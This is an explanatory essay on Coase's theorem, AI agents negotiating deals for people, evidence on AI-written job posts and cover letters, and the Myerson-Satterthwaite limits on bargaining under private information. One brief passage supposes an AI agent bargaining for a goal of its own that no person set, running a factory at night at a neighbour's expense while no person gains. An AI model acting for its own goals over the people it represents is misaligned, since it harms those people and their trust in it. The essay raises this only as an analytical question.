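# Why bargaining among AI agents may fail to produce outcomes humans would endorse

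## Coase's argument and what counts as a good outcome

An externality is a cost or benefit that an action imposes on someone who did not agree to it, such as smoke from a neighbor's chimney. In Coasean bargaining, those who cause an externality and those who bear it settle the matter by private payment. The economist Ronald Coase set out the idea in 1960. Economists have long doubted how widely it can work in practice, because the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal, known as transaction costs, often exceed what the deal is worth.

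AI agents are software systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. Some economists and policy writers expect them to bring transaction costs close to zero by negotiating deals for people. Private deals could then settle many disputes that now go to planners, regulators and courts. Critics doubt that the agents would reach the right deals, and that people would accept whatever deals they reached. Both sides start from Coase's argument.

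### The factory and its neighbour

Most economists before Coase followed Arthur Pigou, who held that whoever causes a harm of this kind should pay for it, usually through a tax. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Stopping a factory from running at night, for example, spares the neighbour but hurts the owner. Coase wrote that the problem "is to avoid the more serious harm."

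Suppose a factory owner gains 100 by running the factory at night and a neighbour loses 150 in sleep and comfort. The loss exceeds the gain by 50. An outcome is efficient if no change to it could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Where money can change hands freely, the efficient outcome is the one with the largest total gains, net of losses. In this example, the factory stays shut at night.

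If the neighbour holds a right to quiet, the factory stays shut at night, because running it is worth only 100 to the owner and the neighbour will not sell the right for less than 150. If the owner instead holds a right to make noise, the neighbour will pay up to 150 for quiet and the owner will accept anything above 100, so they agree on a price in between and the factory still stays shut. The table measures each party's position against a quiet night on which nobody pays.

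| Who holds the right | What happens | Owner | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Factory shut, no payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner, with a deal at 125 | Factory shut, neighbour pays | +125 | −125 | 0 |
| Owner, with no deal | Factory runs | +100 | −150 | −50 |

Who holds the right affects who pays, but not whether the factory runs at night. If the figures were reversed, with a gain of 150 and a loss of 100, the factory would run at night under either rule, and it would pay the neighbour only if she held the right.

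Coase illustrated the point with a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's land. Suppose adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up $3. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he makes the same decision. Coase applied the same reasoning to an English case of 1879, in which a doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen and found that the noise of the machinery kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The judges ordered the confectioner to stop the machinery, believing that they were deciding how the land would be used. Coase argued that if the two men could bargain at no cost, the judges had decided only which of them would have to pay the other.

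A short proof shows why this works for any number of hours, not just for a choice between open and shut. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) takes it from a standard textbook. Let *h* be the hours of night running, and let φ₁(*h*) and φ₂(*h*) be the value in money of those hours to the owner and to the neighbour. The efficient *h* maximizes φ₁(*h*) + φ₂(*h*).

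Suppose that the neighbour holds the right and offers to allow *h* hours for a payment *T*. The owner refuses unless φ₁(*h*) − *T* is at least φ₁(0), which is what he has with a shut factory. The most she can ask is therefore *T* = φ₁(*h*) − φ₁(0). Her own total is φ₂(*h*) + *T*, so she picks the *h* that maximises

φ₁(*h*) + φ₂(*h*) − φ₁(0).

If the owner holds the right instead, he can refuse any offer and run for *h\** hours, the number that suits him best. The payment now goes from her to him, and she picks the *h* that maximises

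φ₁(*h*) + φ₂(*h*) − φ₁(*h\**).

The two expressions differ only by a constant, so both are maximised at the same point. The law changes only the owner's disagreement payoff, which is what he gets if they reach no deal. In the proof, the neighbour makes a single offer that leaves the owner no better off than refusing, which she can do only if she knows φ₁ exactly.

### What the result assumes

George Stigler named the result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Coase had not stated it formally, and Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, counts dozens of later versions, many of them inconsistent with one another. Most claim that bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the right, or both. The result in the factory example requires five conditions to hold.

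The parties must know who has the right, because nobody pays for a right that the seller may not own. In the American disputes that Deryugina and colleagues reviewed, disagreement over whether the polluter was entitled to pollute was a major reason the parties went to court when they might have reached a deal. Deals do happen when the legal threat is credible. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, at well above market value, after residents worried that its coal plant was harming their health and the town's lawyers threatened to sue.

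Coase's argument requires transaction costs to be zero, or at least smaller than the gain from a deal. In the example, that gain is 50. If lawyers and meetings cost 60 and the owner has the right to make noise, the neighbour cannot profitably buy quiet, so the factory runs. If she had held a right to quiet, it would have stayed shut. When transaction costs exceed the gain, the law determines whether the factory runs at night.

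Each side must also know what the outcome is worth to the other. If the neighbour wrongly thinks that night running earns the owner only 40, she will offer 60, and he will refuse. If the owner wrongly believes that she would pay 400, he may hold out for 300, which is more than she would pay. Economists have proved that this kind of private information can prevent efficient deals even when negotiating costs nothing.

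The deal also has to be enforceable. If the neighbour pays 125 in January and the machines start up again in February, she has bought nothing, and a neighbour who foresees this will not pay. Coase assumed that courts would hold people to their bargains.

Finally, there must be no wealth effects, meaning that the value the neighbour puts on quiet must not depend on how rich she is or on whether the law has just given her a valuable right. In Medema's version of the theorem, this condition is needed only for the claim that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the right. Without it, bargaining may still reach an efficient outcome, but that outcome will differ depending on who starts with the right. Statements of the theorem usually also assume that the parties are rational, and some assume that people put the same value on a thing whether they are buying or selling it.

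When experimenters build these conditions into a laboratory, people mostly behave as Coase predicted. In a 1982 experiment described by Deryugina and colleagues, Hoffman and Spitzer put subjects in groups of two or three and gave one or two of them, the "controllers", the power to choose everyone's payoffs. The others could offer money to change the choice, and the experimenter enforced whatever they agreed. With one controller and payoffs that everyone knew, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when subjects had limited information and two controllers had to act together. So the theorem describes real behaviour fairly well when the experimenter supplies clear rights, known values and enforcement, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about settings where nobody has supplied them.

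Much of the dispute over the theorem is about what counts as a transaction cost. On a narrow reading, the term covers only the costs of meeting, haggling and drawing up contracts. The theorem is then false, because people can still bluff even when talking costs nothing. A broad reading adds the cost of learning anything relevant to the deal. This makes the theorem true, but critics complain that it is then true by definition. Medema takes the broad reading and answers that every provable theorem is a tautology in that sense. He also spells out what this reading assumes, which is that people in a world with no transaction costs have all the relevant information, including "everything about everyone else."

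The narrow reading of transaction costs is more useful for judging AI agents because it separates the cost of communicating and contracting from how readily people reveal what an outcome is worth to them, and technology may change these at very different rates. Software that makes messages and contracts almost free has cut transaction costs in the narrow sense, but it may not lead a neighbour to reveal what a quiet night is worth to her.

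### Coase's own view of the zero-cost case

In his 1960 article, Coase called costless dealing "a very unrealistic assumption". A real transaction, he wrote, involves finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, writing the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it, and these steps are often costly enough to prevent the deal. He compared markets with other arrangements, including a single firm that owns all the affected property, government regulation, and doing nothing. He suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he thought it especially likely to do better than bargaining where many people are involved, as they usually are with smoke.

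The bargaining result takes up 14 of the article's 44 pages, by Medema's count, and Coase published nothing further on it for two decades. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called it "the infamous Coase Theorem" and described it as a stepping stone towards the study of economies with positive transaction costs. He had been blunter in 1988, when he wrote that the world of zero transaction costs was one "which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave." Pollock's *Coase on Being Misunderstood* quotes that passage to criticize lawyers and economists who stop reading at the theorem.

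Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay in favour of bargaining by AI agents, grants that the theorem is a benchmark but argues, roughly, that the costs of bargaining are now falling. This argument has some force, because if an agent lowers the cost of the factory deal from 60 to 1, a deal that would have failed goes through, and 49 of the 50 is saved. But lower bargaining costs satisfy only one of the five conditions. Medema warns that the theorem fails when any of its assumptions is relaxed, so bringing those costs close to zero doesn't guarantee a nearly efficient outcome.

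### Three standards for a good outcome

Even when all five conditions hold, the outcome of a bargain can be judged by three different standards, and people on opposite sides of the debate often have different ones in mind.

The least demanding standard is that an outcome be *efficient for those at the table*, meaning that the parties to the deal could not change it so that one gained and none lost. The proof above establishes this for a world of two people.

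An outcome is *efficient for everyone affected* if the same is true when third parties, the people a deal affects but who have no say in it, are also counted. The two standards agree when everyone affected takes part in the bargaining, as in the simple factory example.

An outcome is *endorsed by those affected* if they would accept it when informed, considering its fairness and their rights as well as the total gains.

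A small change to the example shows how the standards can differ. The owner can now spend 20 to turn the factory's fans away from the neighbour and towards a block of flats, whose tenants would lose 200 between them. The combined total for the owner and the neighbour is 0 with the factory shut, −50 with it running as before, and 80 with the fans turned. They agree to turn the fans, and would do so whichever of them held the right. No other arrangement leaves the two of them better off in total, so the deal is efficient for them. With the tenants included, the total is −120. The tenants would have paid up to 200 to stop something worth 80 to the other two, so the outcome is inefficient once everyone affected is counted. The tenants also have good reason to reject it, because they get the noise without a say or a payment.

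Including the tenants in the negotiation would fix the inefficiency, but not necessarily the complaint. In the original case, the owner holds the right and the neighbour pays him 125 to keep his factory shut. That outcome is efficient for everyone affected, but she may still think it outrageous that she has to pay for a night's sleep. The theorem doesn't address her objection, because it takes the starting rights as given. Harris and Roach make a related point in their environmental economics textbook, that an exchange can look voluntary and yet be coercive.

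Payments are limited evidence of a good outcome, though an economist may prefer them to endorsement as a test because nobody can observe what people would accept if they were fully informed. As Deryugina and colleagues point out, a completed bargain shows that the parties preferred it to no bargain, but not how close it came to the best one available. A payment between two people also doesn't show how the bargain affected anyone else. Coase did not claim that total value was all that mattered. He measured outcomes by the market value of production, as was usual in that part of economics, but wrote that a choice between social arrangements should rest on broader grounds. Citing Frank Knight, he added that problems of welfare economics "must ultimately dissolve into a study of aesthetics and morals."

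Some evidence suggests that people care about both fairness and total gains. A survey of bargaining experiments with full information and no transaction costs found that subjects playing for small sums tended to choose a fair split over the efficient outcome, but moved towards the efficient outcome as the sums grew. This is evidence against treating efficiency as a stand-in for what people would endorse, and equally against assuming they would reject any unequal deal, however large the gain.

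### For whom an agent bargains

The theorem takes the parties' values as given. It is usually clear whose values these are when the parties are human, but it may not be when they are AI agents.

In most proposals, an agent bargains for a principal, the person or organisation it represents. Krier imagines a personal advocate closely tied to its user. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of AI agents in digital markets, likewise describes agents acting for "human principals", and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, hopes for "faithful representatives." In the factory example, such an agent would negotiate on the basis of the neighbour's 150, and any gain would go to her. If it misjudges that figure, or puts closing deals ahead of her sleep, it doesn't really represent her.

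An agent might instead bargain for itself, pursuing a goal that no person set or profits from. Suppose such an agent runs the factory and values running it at night at 200, while the neighbour still loses 150. The factory will run at night whoever holds the right, which is efficient under the theorem because the net gain is 50. But the 200 is a benefit to the agent alone. If the neighbour holds the right, she receives at least 150 and is no worse off. If the agent holds it, she loses 150 and no person gains anything. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether the agent's goals should count at all. Coase had no reason to address this question because his examples, such as the rancher and the confectioner, involved only people's interests.

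## The case for letting AI agents bargain

The fullest case for Coasean bargaining by AI agents is a 2025 essay by Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but published it in a personal capacity. He argues that governments regulate because transaction costs prevented the millions of people harmed by noise or fumes from striking their own deals, which left the decision to a planner by default. In his view, planners write crude rules that organised interests learn to bend, and if agents remove transaction costs, they also remove much of the reason for having a planner.

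### From one street to 10,000 residents

Krier expects a large population of specialised agents rather than a single all-knowing machine, because running a very general model for every small job would be expensive. Each user would have a personal advocate, an agent that learns its user's preferences through conversation and experience. It might learn that she will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or that she will share a car if this adds less than ten minutes to her journey. Nobody would pay a lawyer to negotiate over such fine preferences, but an agent could do it for next to nothing. Krier guesses that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies.

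His main example is a delivery truck whose route runs past the home of a child with asthma. The agents for the family and their neighbours each post a price for entering the street, and the truck's agent compares the total with the cost of another route. Suppose the households together want 6 to put up with the fumes. If a detour costs the haulier 4, the truck takes it. If the detour costs 9, the truck drives through, the households get their 6 and the haulier still saves 3. A ban on diesel trucks would force the detour in both cases, and an unrestricted road would let the truck through in both. The fee produces the efficient result each time, provided that 6 is the amount the households would really need.

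The price can also fall. When a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, Krier expects the agents along her route to waive their fees or even pay to clear the road, because their users want her to get there. He contrasts this with a scheme in his old London neighbourhood that shut out cars at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With agents, a taxi could pay to drive through. For diet, he similarly suggests that an insurer's agent could offer a customer a lower premium if she let her own agent steer her away from sweet things, instead of a government taxing sugar for everyone.

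A factory that wants to raise its emissions may harm thousands of people, while a truck on one street bothers only a few households. Krier is more hopeful than Coase was about bargaining among large numbers of people. Suppose the extra smoke would cost each of 10,000 residents 300. Together they would lose 3 million, but no single resident would spend more than 300 on fighting it, and nobody has the time to organise the others. Krier imagines their agents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming one price for the whole group. The factory would then have to weigh its plans against the full loss of 3 million.

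He thinks this would especially protect poor districts, because a polluter today is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if the harm is greater in the favela. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would likewise have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose the use of it.

Agreeing on a price is harder for such a coalition than exchanging messages quickly, because any resident might do better by demanding more than the rest. To address this, Krier proposes a tax on inflated claims and a bargaining club that makes a single group offer.

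### The argument from local knowledge

Low transaction costs explain how bargaining could replace a planner. To argue that it would do better than a planner, Krier relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among people who each know a small part of them. People can't put some of this knowledge into words and reveal it only through their choices. Krier cites Alain Bertaud, a writer on urban planning, who observed that planners cannot know why a household prefers one location to another. Airlines have the same problem on a smaller scale. They can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one and fear a flood of requests they can't check, so they serve nuts to everybody. Krier thinks agents could convey how strong each passenger's need is and arrange compensation to match.

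Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, grant that Hayek's argument held for the knowledge of his day and argue that AI weakens it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, like a café chain and the people who run its branches. Each party chooses how much effort to invest, which no contract can specify, and they later divide the surplus according to what each adds to the groups it could join. Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by one manager when she works with headquarters using only her own branch. Joint direction of both branches multiplies that value by λ, and α is the share of it that she could realise alone. One part of her incentive is the same whoever owns the branches. The rest is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns them and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers do. The first is larger when

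λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also invests more when it owns more, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. If the manager could realise a fifth of the value on her own, joint direction would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

The model represents Hayek's point as knowledge that cannot leave the manager's head. The second branch is useless without the second manager's knowledge, so owning it gives headquarters nothing extra to offer the first manager. Taking away the first manager's own branch weakens her reason to invest. The managers should therefore own the branches. But once software can record and copy what they know, the condition above applies again, and central control may win. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer always wanted peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's head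 office can now learn this kind of preference from its sales data.

In a Justified Posteriors podcast interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier said that much local knowledge is still not written down, and he doubted that one giant model could guess it all. He accepted that central provision can work where everyone wants the same thing, and that Walmart gains a great deal from its size, but pointed out that even Walmart depends on outside suppliers and local labour.

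This argument supports many small agents over one large model better than it supports bargaining over planning. An agent that bargains for its user has to turn her wishes into a price that other software can read, and a city government could collect those prices too. Krier wants users to control their own profiles, and he suggests cryptographic methods that would let an agent communicate a preference without exposing the data behind it. Decisions would then stay local because people had chosen to keep their data private, whereas Hayek argued that no planner could ever have it. Krier also objects that special interests capture planners. That objection does not depend on who has the information, and nothing in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model rebuts it. They themselves warn that central economic power can lead to central political power.

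### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier concedes that if the haulier agrees to the clean-air fee and then refuses to pay, somebody has to make it pay. Software could hold the money in escrow until the truck has passed, and agents could avoid dealing with known cheats. These measures might settle many small cases, but he accepts that courts must back the system. Deals with the government itself are harder to enforce, because no higher authority can hold it to its promises. Krier, who takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, calls it tricky. He hopes that public records of every deal would make a breach politically damaging and that automated audits would catch more corruption.

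Krier leaves the choice of starting rights to democratic politics, and his default is the rights established by centuries of case law. He would have governments or charities fund basic agents for people who can't afford them.

Krier would take some community matters out of the price system. Agents would use payments to settle commercial questions, like delivery routes, and equally weighted votes to settle questions about a community's values. The line between the two is hard to find even in his essay. He lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, but in his example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, the developer buys the homeowners' consent. The choice of method could easily decide the case, because a homeowner who is short of money may sell her consent to a building she would have voted against.

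Bargaining does not cover catastrophic risks. No offer would dissuade a person who means to release a pathogen, and Krier says his system can do little about such people. The state must forbid anything that could kill on that scale, though he thinks it might use the same agents to coordinate its defences.

Agents could still bargain over many things, including noise, parking, truck routes and perhaps land use. Krier expects people to start with the office thermostat or household chores, and to trust agents with city planning only after seeing them handle smaller things well.

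### The economists' version

Krier offers a vision without a model or data of his own. The economists Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning, Andrey Fradkin and John Horton make a more guarded case in *The Coasean Singularity?*, which concerns markets such as shopping, hiring and housing and barely covers smoke or noise between neighbours. They observe that many transaction costs, from learning prices to checking compliance, are costs of human labour, and that an agent could do the same work for the price of the computing. People will hand over such work when an agent decides better than they would, or when it decides slightly worse but saves them the trouble. The economists expect people to adopt agents first where they already pay brokers or rely on large matching platforms, as in housing and job search.

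Agents are also likely to bargain differently from people. Standard models of bargaining assume that both sides are impatient, because time and attention are scarce. An agent is limited more by computing power than by patience, so it can start talks earlier, keep many going at once and hold out longer. The chapter's example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. A tenant with such an agent could compare real offers from a dozen landlords, when she might have had the energy to deal with only two herself. The gain is less certain when the landlords also have agents, because impatience is one reason people settle.

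In some markets, agents could make it practical to replace haggling with better rules. One example is deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each worker applies to her first choice of job. Each employer with one vacancy provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. The rounds continue until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches, and no worker can get a better job by misstating her preferences. But the procedure needs full rankings, and nobody is going to rank thousands of jobs. An agent could work out the ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants.

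Another design lets people get answers to awkward questions without revealing why they want them. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the question suggests about her plans. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers, the questions reveal nothing about either side. Agents can also hold auctions for purchases too small for a person to bother. In an example from Horton's slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, a man searches for toothpaste and his agent immediately holds an auction. It gives the sellers a file on his tastes and dental history, along with a formula for scoring their bids, and demands offers within ten milliseconds.

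The five economists leave the net effect on people's welfare as an empirical question. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. Firms may respond to AI agents that shop tirelessly by making prices more confusing, and a seller who learns more about a buyer may use that knowledge to charge her more.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published discussion of the chapter, Rothschild finds its account of early adoption convincing while people fit agents into their existing ways of working. Once businesses rebuild themselves around agents, he thinks the returns may come from huge numbers of trades too small to be worth a person's time, some for less than a cent. Krier's clean-air fee is roughly this kind of trade.

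Rothschild worries most about platforms. A large marketplace can stop outside agents from communicating freely with the sellers on its site. Even if messages between agents cost almost nothing to send, the platform might keep it expensive for users to take their business elsewhere, and would then take much of the gain. Transaction costs may therefore persist because platforms choose to keep them, long after the technical reasons for them have gone.

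He also argues that an agent should be judged against the person or human-run system it would replace, not against an all-knowing ideal, and people are often vague about what they want. He adds that mistakes matter much more when an agent can commit its user's money than when it only draws up a shortlist. By his standard, a bargain between agents would have to improve on the current noise rule or neighbours' quarrel to be worth having, but it need not be perfectly efficient.

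### When asking costs nothing

The economists themselves warn about congestion. An agent that can apply for one job in seconds can apply for hundreds. Each application may be worth sending to the applicant, but the employer has to sort through them all, which is an externality. Employers also lose information. A tailored letter that took an hour to write showed that the writer wanted the job, but an agent can produce the same letter for somebody who never read the advertisement.

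Employers can cause the flood too. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour market that offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, yet the number of matches did not rise. The additional posts came from employers less intent on hiring, and jobseekers wasted time on these posts. The welfare loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

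In MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, Wiles explains what went wrong. Applicants used to take a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious. With the tool, posts all came out at about the same length, and the ones employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo in mid-2023. A current model would probably write less generic posts, but it would not stop employers from posting a job just to see who is out there.

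Workers' letters lost their value in much the same way. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a market on Freelancer.com where bids ranged from $30 to $250. They found that before language models spread, making an application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as cutting her bid by $26. Afterwards, this advantage shrank sharply. They then simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often, although total surplus fell by only 1%.

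Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after the same site introduced its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. In a sample of more than five million applications, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, a result they call preliminary.

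There is therefore strong evidence that letters lose their value as a signal when they become easy to write. The evidence that this does much damage to the market as a whole is weaker, because employers turned to other signals, though these may be poor substitutes. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Slower effects may also matter. Bagga and Mann (2026) find that easier contact makes firms choosier and keeps vacancies open longer, a trend that began with online job search and that AI has accelerated. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, leave open whether congestion could cancel out the gains from easier search altogether.

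Recipients' agents can help with the sorting. The chapter cites a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel as evidence that jobseekers can do better when an AI interviews them than when a human does. Horton nevertheless predicts resistance where only one side spends time. A candidate who knows that the firm could be interviewing thousands of others at no cost has little reason to give up an hour. In his slides, Horton advises people never to haggle with a robot.

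Krier's streets could have the same problem. When a resident gives up an evening to object to a new bar, the council learns something from the objection. It would learn nothing if every resident's agent objected to every application. A developer's agent could also send thousands of trial offers just to find out how little each household would accept.

The obvious remedy is to make posting harder again. The five economists expect platforms to charge for each post or limit the number of posts. They point to Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and now lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. They note that the reasoning is Pigou's. Bargaining was meant to make his taxes unnecessary, but it would need something like a small tax, set by a platform, to keep working. Wiles suggests charging 10 cents or a dollar for using AI to create a job post.

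A fee like that should deter people with little interest in a deal, but it may not restore information about quality. In Galdin and Silbert's model, letters were informative because able workers found a good one easier to write, whereas a flat fee costs everyone the same. Freelancer.com already limited applications when Cui and colleagues studied it. Free members could send 6 a month, and $8.95 bought 100, or about nine cents each. Tailored letters still lost much of their value there. The right fee would be even harder to find for bargains over fumes or noise. A dollar per offer would barely deter a property developer, but it would eliminate the trades worth a few cents that only agents could have made.

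## The objection from private information

A posting fee can discourage idle offers, but it doesn't stop serious bargainers from hiding how far they would go. Suppose a factory owner would accept 100 for a quiet night and his neighbour would pay up to 150. These limits are their reservation prices, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay. Each limit is private information, which one party knows and the other can't check, so the owner has good reason to say he needs 160, and the neighbour has good reason to say she can't go above 90. If both stick to these claims, they lose the deal.

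Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can get bargainers to reveal their private information truthfully and still complete every worthwhile deal, unless an outsider subsidizes it. The result covers both mediation and auctions.

### What the theorem says

A seller owns an indivisible object that one buyer may want. It is worth *c* to the seller and *v* to the buyer. If the factory owner has the right to make noise, the object is a quiet night, *c* is the profit he would give up, and *v* is what the quiet is worth to his neighbour.

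The theorem assumes that *c* and *v* are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Each is drawn from an interval on which its probability density is continuous and positive. Both parties know these distributions, but only the seller knows *c* and only the buyer knows *v*. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, and there are no wealth effects. The two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile.

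A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' reports or offers into a decision and payments. Under these assumptions, no mechanism has all four of the following properties:

- It is incentive compatible, which means that each party does best on average by reporting truthfully if the other does so too.
- Participation is voluntary. Whatever a party's own value, it expects to be no worse off than if it had refused.
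- It needs no outside money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- It is efficient. The object changes hands whenever *v* is above *c* and never when *v* is below *c*.

Any three of them can hold together.

### Why truth costs more than trade creates

In the standard example, *c* and *v* are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade is worthwhile half the time, and the average gain from a worthwhile trade is 1/3, so an efficient mechanism would produce expected gains of 1/6.

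To keep a buyer truthful, the mechanism must let her gain more when her value is higher. Under an efficient rule, a buyer with value *v* gets the object whenever the seller's cost is below *v*, which happens with probability *v*. If her value were higher by a tiny amount ε, she could still report *v*, get the object just as often on the same terms, and gain an extra ε each time. She will report the higher value only if she gains at least as much by doing so, so her expected gain must rise by at least *v*ε. A buyer with value 0 can't expect a loss, because she could refuse to take part. Adding up the increases from 0 to *v* gives a buyer with value *v* an expected gain of at least *v*²/2. This minimum averages 1/6 over all possible buyers.

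The same reasoning applies to the seller, who sells with probability 1 − *c* and must expect to gain at least (1 − *c*)²/2. This minimum also averages 1/6. Together the two parties need 1/3 to stay honest, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider must supply the other 1/6.

For other probabilities, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest sufficient subsidy as

∫ (1 − *F*ᵥ(*t*)) *F*꜀(*t*) d*t*,

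where *F*꜀(*t*) is the probability that the seller's cost is below *t* and *F*ᵥ(*t*) the probability that the buyer's value is. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. It is positive whenever the two intervals overlap, which proves the theorem.

In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) reach the same result from a particular payment rule. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value, so neither can improve the price by lying. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Each gains 0.5, but the trade creates only 0.5 in total, which leaves a shortfall of 0.5. An entry fee can't recover the shortfall in the standard example, because a buyer with a value near 0 and a seller with a cost near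 1 expect to gain almost nothing and would stay away. Charging them less would give everyone a reason to report such figures.

### The best result without a subsidy

In the standard example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if participation is voluntary and nobody adds money, the average gap between *v* and *c* among completed trades must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile trade went through, the average would be only 1/3, so some of the less valuable trades have to go. Suppose that the parties trade only when the gap is at least *k*. The average gap is then (1 + 2*k*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *k* is 1/4. A gap of size *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the expected gains are

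∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84% of the maximum.

A simple game achieves this. Both sides write down a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies each of which is the best reply to the other, in which the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2. In this equilibrium, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

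The table compares this result with some other rules in the same example.

| Rule | When the parties trade | Chance of trade | Expected gains | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | *v* > *c* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best without a subsidy | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *v* ≥ 1/2 ≥ *c* | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller makes one final offer | *v* ≥ (1 + *c*)/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
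| Broker maximises its own profit | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

The broker in the last row controls the only way the two can trade. It earns the most by blocking three quarters of the worthwhile trades, which is another reason to share Rothschild's worry about platforms that keep outside agents away from their sellers.

The theorem proves that some gains are lost, but the loss may be small. Suppose that the owner's profit from a night's running is between 80 and 120 and the neighbour's loss is between 110 and 190, with all values equally likely. The intervals overlap only between 110 and 120. Full efficiency would need a subsidy of about 8 on expected gains of about 50, but a fixed price of 120 would capture about 96% of those gains without any subsidy. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that if the median seller's cost is below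 the median buyer's value, a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains.

If the neighbour's loss were always above 125, a price between 120 and 125 would suit both parties every time, and the theorem would not apply. But Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, show that deals can still fail when the gap between the intervals is small and one side has much more bargaining power, because that side will risk losing the deal to get a better price. With a large enough gap, bargaining never breaks down. They suggest that dealings between hospitals and insurers may be like this. Coasean bargaining therefore looks most promising where one side obviously cares far more than the other, but a regulator could probably guess the right answer in those cases too.

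### Why faster talk does not help

The theorem already lets the parties exchange as many messages as they like at no cost. It covers every bargaining procedure because of the revelation principle. Suppose that under some procedure each side has settled on its best strategy against the other, and that a broker then asks each side in confidence for its reservation price and plays those same strategies for them. If a side could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original bargaining, so its strategy wasn't the best after all. Every procedure therefore gives the same results as some mechanism in which both sides report truthfully. In the standard example, the limit holds, as Myerson and Satterthwaite put it, "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be."

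Together, two AI agents come close to being such a broker, since each takes a figure from its user and bargains for her. They can finish in a second a negotiation that would take people a week, but this speed does not raise the limit of 9/64.

Bargaining for longer doesn't help either. Ausubel and colleagues extend the result to bargaining over time, provided that both sides discount later gains at the same rate *r*. A trade after a delay *t* is worth only e^(−*rt*) of an immediate one, and this fraction replaces the probability of trade in the proof. Delay can reveal information because waiting loses value, so a seller who turns down a good offer for a month probably does have a high cost. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents will be more patient than people, but an agent that loses little by waiting has to wait longer to reveal the same information.

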